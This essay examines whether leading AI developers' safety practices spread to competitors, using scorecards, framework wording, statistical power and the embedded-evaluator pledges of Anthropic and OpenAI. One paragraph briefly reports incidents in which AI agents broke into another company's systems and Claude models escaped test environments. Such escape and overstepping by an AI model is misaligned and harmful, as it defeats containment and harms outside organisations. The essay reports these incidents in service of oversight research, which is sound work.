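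Laws may have contributed to the later changes. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that publishes a strict promise risks a penalty for breaking it. The safest response is to publish a detailed framework with fewer firm promises, and FLI's reviewers found roughly this pattern of fuller frameworks with "weak teeth". I think this explanation is plausible for changes made in 2026, but it can't explain OpenAI's clause, which came five months before the law passed. Anthropic also gave a different reason for its revision.

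Whatever their cause, the competitor clauses are evidence that β in the equation is above zero. A company that makes its safeguards depend on those of its competitors is announcing that it will follow them, at least on this point. The clauses also make the industry more sensitive to outside pressure. An outside push of 0.2 points moves the average by 0.25 points if β is 0.2 and by 0.4 points if β is 0.5. A higher β amplifies pushes that lower the average just as much.

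Companies' recent calls for restraint are conditional in the same way. The Future of Life Institute points out that the pauses these companies endorse would start only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the US and China, all stopped at once on the same verifiable terms. No company has committed to stopping first. One careful developer could not start such a pause by example, though an agreement between governments might.

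## Tests that could isolate the influence of leading developers

Average scores can't separate Anthropic's influence from that of laws, incidents and the ratings themselves, but more detailed evidence might. Researchers could compare practices that a law requires with practices it doesn't, track when each company adopted a particular practice, trace wording from one company's documents to another's, or look for a company that says it is matching a competitor. Each method can mislead for different reasons, so agreement between them would be fairly convincing.

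### Practices inside and outside the law

In its July 2026 grading sheets, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) matched its indicators to provisions of the EU code of practice and of laws in California, New York and Illinois. For dangerous-capability testing, for example, the EU code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations. The state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, and to say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

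With this mapping, a researcher could sort the indicators by whether a law applies to them, score every company on each one before and after the law, and compare the changes. To isolate Anthropic's influence, the researcher would also need to separate the practices Anthropic had already adopted from those it hadn't.

The numbers below are invented. They are average scores for Anthropic's competitors on a four-point scale. The last two rows cover the same number of indicators.

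| Practices | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law applies | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Law doesn't apply | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Law doesn't apply, Anthropic already did it | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Law doesn't apply, Anthropic didn't do it | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 |

The law's estimated effect is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 points. Anthropic's estimated influence is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points, which is how much more scores rose for practices where Anthropic had set an example than for the others, among practices the law doesn't cover. Both estimates assume that the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Earlier editions can partly check this, since the groups should have moved together before the law.

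**Anticipation** makes the law's effect look too small. Suppose companies start preparing while lawmakers are still debating, and gain 0.3 points before the first measurement. The first row then starts at 1.3, the change is 0.7, and the estimated effect halves to 0.3. The first measurement should therefore be taken before companies expect the law. FLI has no such measurement for EU law because its first edition came out after the EU adopted the AI Act.

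**Spillover** occurs when the law also changes practices that it doesn't mention. Staff hired to write the required reports may also publish other things. If that accounts for 0.2 of the 0.4 points in the second row, the law's true effect on the practices it covers is 0.8, not 0.6. The estimate for Anthropic is still right if the spillover is equal in the last two rows. Spillover can also be negative, if companies move staff from voluntary work to compliance.

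This design is biased against Anthropic because lawmakers may have copied a requirement from its policy, and the calculation would attribute the result to the law. It could also favour Anthropic if the company tends to adopt practices that are cheap or popular with customers and that competitors would have adopted anyway.

Nobody can run the comparison on FLI's published results, because FLI grades only whole domains. Someone would have to score the indicators separately, preferably without knowing which ones the laws cover.

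### How soon others follow

Published documents are easier to date than gradual improvements in testing. For this test, a researcher finds out when each company adopted a particular practice and calculates whether adoption became more frequent after the leader adopted it. Leaving out companies that never adopt the practice would make it seem to spread faster than it did.

The available dates are rough. For example, OpenAI was the only rated company that had published its full whistleblowing policy by 24 June 2025, when FLI stopped collecting evidence for its second edition. Anthropic published its own in the next 344 days, before FLI's cut-off of 3 June 2026. By then, Google DeepMind and Meta had only shared details in FLI's survey or published related material, and the other five companies in the index had no public policy. FLI's editions don't show how long Anthropic took to follow OpenAI,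 but archived copies of the companies' websites could narrow that down to days.

This case is more useful than most because the press reports before OpenAI published its policy were about OpenAI's own contracts, so they put less pressure on its competitors. If those competitors then publish policies too, OpenAI's example is a more plausible cause than if one event had pushed all the companies to act. They could instead be following FLI's advice to match OpenAI.

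Anthropic's practice of publishing its system prompts has not spread in the same way. By June 2025, Anthropic and xAI had published theirs. None of the other five companies then in the index did so over the next 344 days, or about 57 company-months in total. This is evidence against fast imitation but not slow imitation. If each company had a 5 percent chance of adopting the practice in any month, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none would adopt it over this period.

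Publication dates can also give the wrong order of influence. A company may spend a year preparing a policy and still publish it a week after a competitor that started later.

### Shared wording in safety frameworks

If one company modeled its framework on another's, the text may show it. METR, an evaluation group, has collected much of the material for such a test. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) described what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies and checks each framework for nine elements. The frameworks of the original three companies contain all nine elements. The table gives counts for the other nine companies.

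| Element | Later companies that include it (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 9 |
| Accountability | 9 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 9 |
| Protection of model weights | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 |
| Conditions for halting release | 6 |
| Timing of evaluations | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 4 |

The later companies clearly adopted a common form, though they adopted its more demanding parts less often. These counts can't show whose framework they used, because METR started from features that the first three companies shared. The lists of dangers can't show this either. Amazon covers the same three dangers as Anthropic: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. But OpenAI's list is nearly identical, so Amazon could have taken its list from either company or from neither.

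Unusual details are better clues to copying. Scholars work out which manuscript a scribe copied by looking for shared mistakes, since two scribes rarely make the same mistake independently. The equivalent in frameworks is an odd phrase or an arbitrary example. Microsoft and OpenAI both use the phrase "highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft and Anthropic both use an education in science or engineering to illustrate how skilled a weapon-maker might be. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" seems to combine Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds". From this small sample, companies seem to have borrowed from several others, not only from Anthropic.

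A proper test would need every version of every framework to establish who used a phrase first. METR's comparison doesn't show this because it quotes the versions current in late 2025, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both revised theirs. Researchers would also have to set aside any wording that appears in a shared source and see which distinctive phrases remain.

The frameworks have several common sources, including METR. METR's *Published company policies* offers companies two example drafts and help with writing their own. Two companies that used the same draft or adviser could produce similar texts without reading each other's. Governments also supply templates. The EU code calls for measurable tiers of risk, and California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds, so frameworks written since 2025 will look alike for legal reasons. Older documents are therefore better evidence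 of leading developers' influence.

Comparing framework texts also leaves out companies that haven't published one. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, and two more, IBM and Samsung, have published only related documents. A study of the other twelve could find plenty of borrowing from leading developers and still miss that their example hadn't led the remaining eight to publish frameworks.

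### A promise to match Anthropic

The most direct evidence of influence is a company's own statement that it is following another. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that day by pledging to do the same.

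Anthropic acted first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reported on 15 October that Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

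OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with four groups that study AI safety: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Researchers quickly objected that the access was narrower than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

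To judge whether Anthropic changed OpenAI's behaviour, we also need to know what OpenAI did before September. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj) describes an earlier pilot in which the safety groups METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August.

| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, from October | OpenAI, from November |
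|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Six from METR; SecureBio and others with less access | Six from Apollo; also Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff not on an approved list |
| Publication | Broad summary only | METR publishes without a veto | Apollo publishes two reports |
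| Redactions | Evaluators can't disclose them | Narrow; METR can question them in public | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI had therefore begun giving evaluators access almost two months before Amodei's commitment. Its November terms are more open than its summer ones, particularly on redactions. This brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic's terms, but METR and Redwood had expected more transparency in future evaluations anyway, and some evaluations before the summer pilot had already allowed evaluators to disclose redactions.

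The July incidents are an obvious common cause of both promises, because they gave each company good reason to want outside scrutiny, whatever its competitor did. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. METR looked into the incidents at both companies, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But the incidents don't explain why Altman made his promise on the same day as Amodei, or why he promised the same kind of access.

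Government pressure is a third possibility. In late September several developers signed a voluntary White House accord on outside assessments, and OpenAI's November post cites the accord but not Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it. California sued OpenAI over the incidents at about the time of the announcement. The lawsuit probably didn't prompt the assessments, because CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) had already reported in October that OpenAI was finalising the contracts.

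Amodei's commitment very probably influenced the timing and wording of Altman's promise, but it is much less clear that the commitment changed what OpenAI did. METR may have influenced both companies, since it negotiated with each and published its own proposed terms the day before Anthropic announced its arrangement.

Few cases are this well documented. Companies seldom say when they are copying a competitor, and those that promise to do so may not follow through. A company may also credit a law when its real reason was embarrassment. Internal emails and board minutes would be better evidence, and lawsuits such as California's may make some of them public.

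### Why six to nine companies are too few

With so few companies, a test's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) is low even for strong effects. Suppose that without Anthropic's influence, each of the other five companies in FLI's fixed panel is as likely to improve on some practice as to get worse. All five would then improve by chance 1 time in 32, and four or more would improve 6 times in 32. Under the usual limit of 1 in 20, only improvement by all five would count as evidence.

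Now suppose that Anthropic's example raises each company's chance of improving to 75 percent. The chance of a clean sweep is

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

so the test would miss this large effect about three times in four. With all eight of Anthropic's competitors in the July 2026 index, seven improvements would be enough, and the chance of detecting the effect would rise to 37 percent. Reaching 80 percent would take 23 competitors, which is more than the number of companies that have signed the Seoul commitments.

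Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the companies as independent. If the changes in n companies' scores have an average correlation of r, they reveal as much about the average change as

n / [1 + (n − 1) · r]

independent companies would. For six companies and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7 companies. Influence between companies creates exactly this kind of correlation, so the stronger the effect, the less each additional company adds.

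New scorecard editions add evidence slowly. Four editions give three changes in average scores, and only the latest change falls entirely after California passed SB 53. The changes also aren't independent, since unusually lenient grading in one edition makes the change up to that edition look larger and the next change smaller. Comparing many practices within each company is therefore more promising than waiting for a clear trend in the averages, although practices at the same company are also correlated.

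### What raters could change

Raters could learn a lot by scoring old evidence with their current criteria. FLI could give its present reviewers the 2024 evidence and the latest evidence together, in random order and without dates. Reviewers would often guess the year, but changes in the panel and the indicators would no longer distort the comparison. But FLI never collected 2024 evidence for some of its newer indicators, and it can't ask companies to answer a survey as they would have two years ago.

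SaferAI would have an easier task because it rates only documents, and old versions still exist. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4. Scoring all nine on SaferAI's 65 criteria would take 585 judgements, fewer than the 780 that Stelling and colleagues published for a single round. The scores would show which promises each revision strengthened or weakened. Scoring other companies' policies in the same way would show whether similar changes followed.

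A fixed core of indicators would prevent much of the problem. FLI kept all 35 of its December 2025 indicators in July 2026 and added two, so those 35 could serve as that core. To let readers remove the effect of the additions, FLI could ask reviewers for a second domain grade based only on the core. When it has to replace an indicator, it could score both the old and new sets for one edition, much as statisticians link price indices when the basket of goods changes. However, companies could learn to game a fixed list, as with standardised ESG ratings.

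Publishing each reviewer's grades would let outsiders compare editions using only the reviewers who graded the same company and domain both times. It would also show how much reviewers disagree. But reviewers would lose their confidentiality, and replacing names with numbers wouldn't fully protect it. Robert Trager was the only new reviewer in July 2026, for example, so a number that first appeared in that edition would be his. FLI could avoid this by publishing only the average change among returning reviewers, with a measure of their disagreement.

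Raters could also record when each company adopted a practice and state in advance what they would count as imitation. The use of embedded evaluators is a good candidate for this test. CNBC reported in October that the evaluators' level of access was still an open question, so a rater could list the terms Anthropic gave METR, note which ones the White House accord requires, and check in later editions whether other developers adopt the terms it doesn't require.
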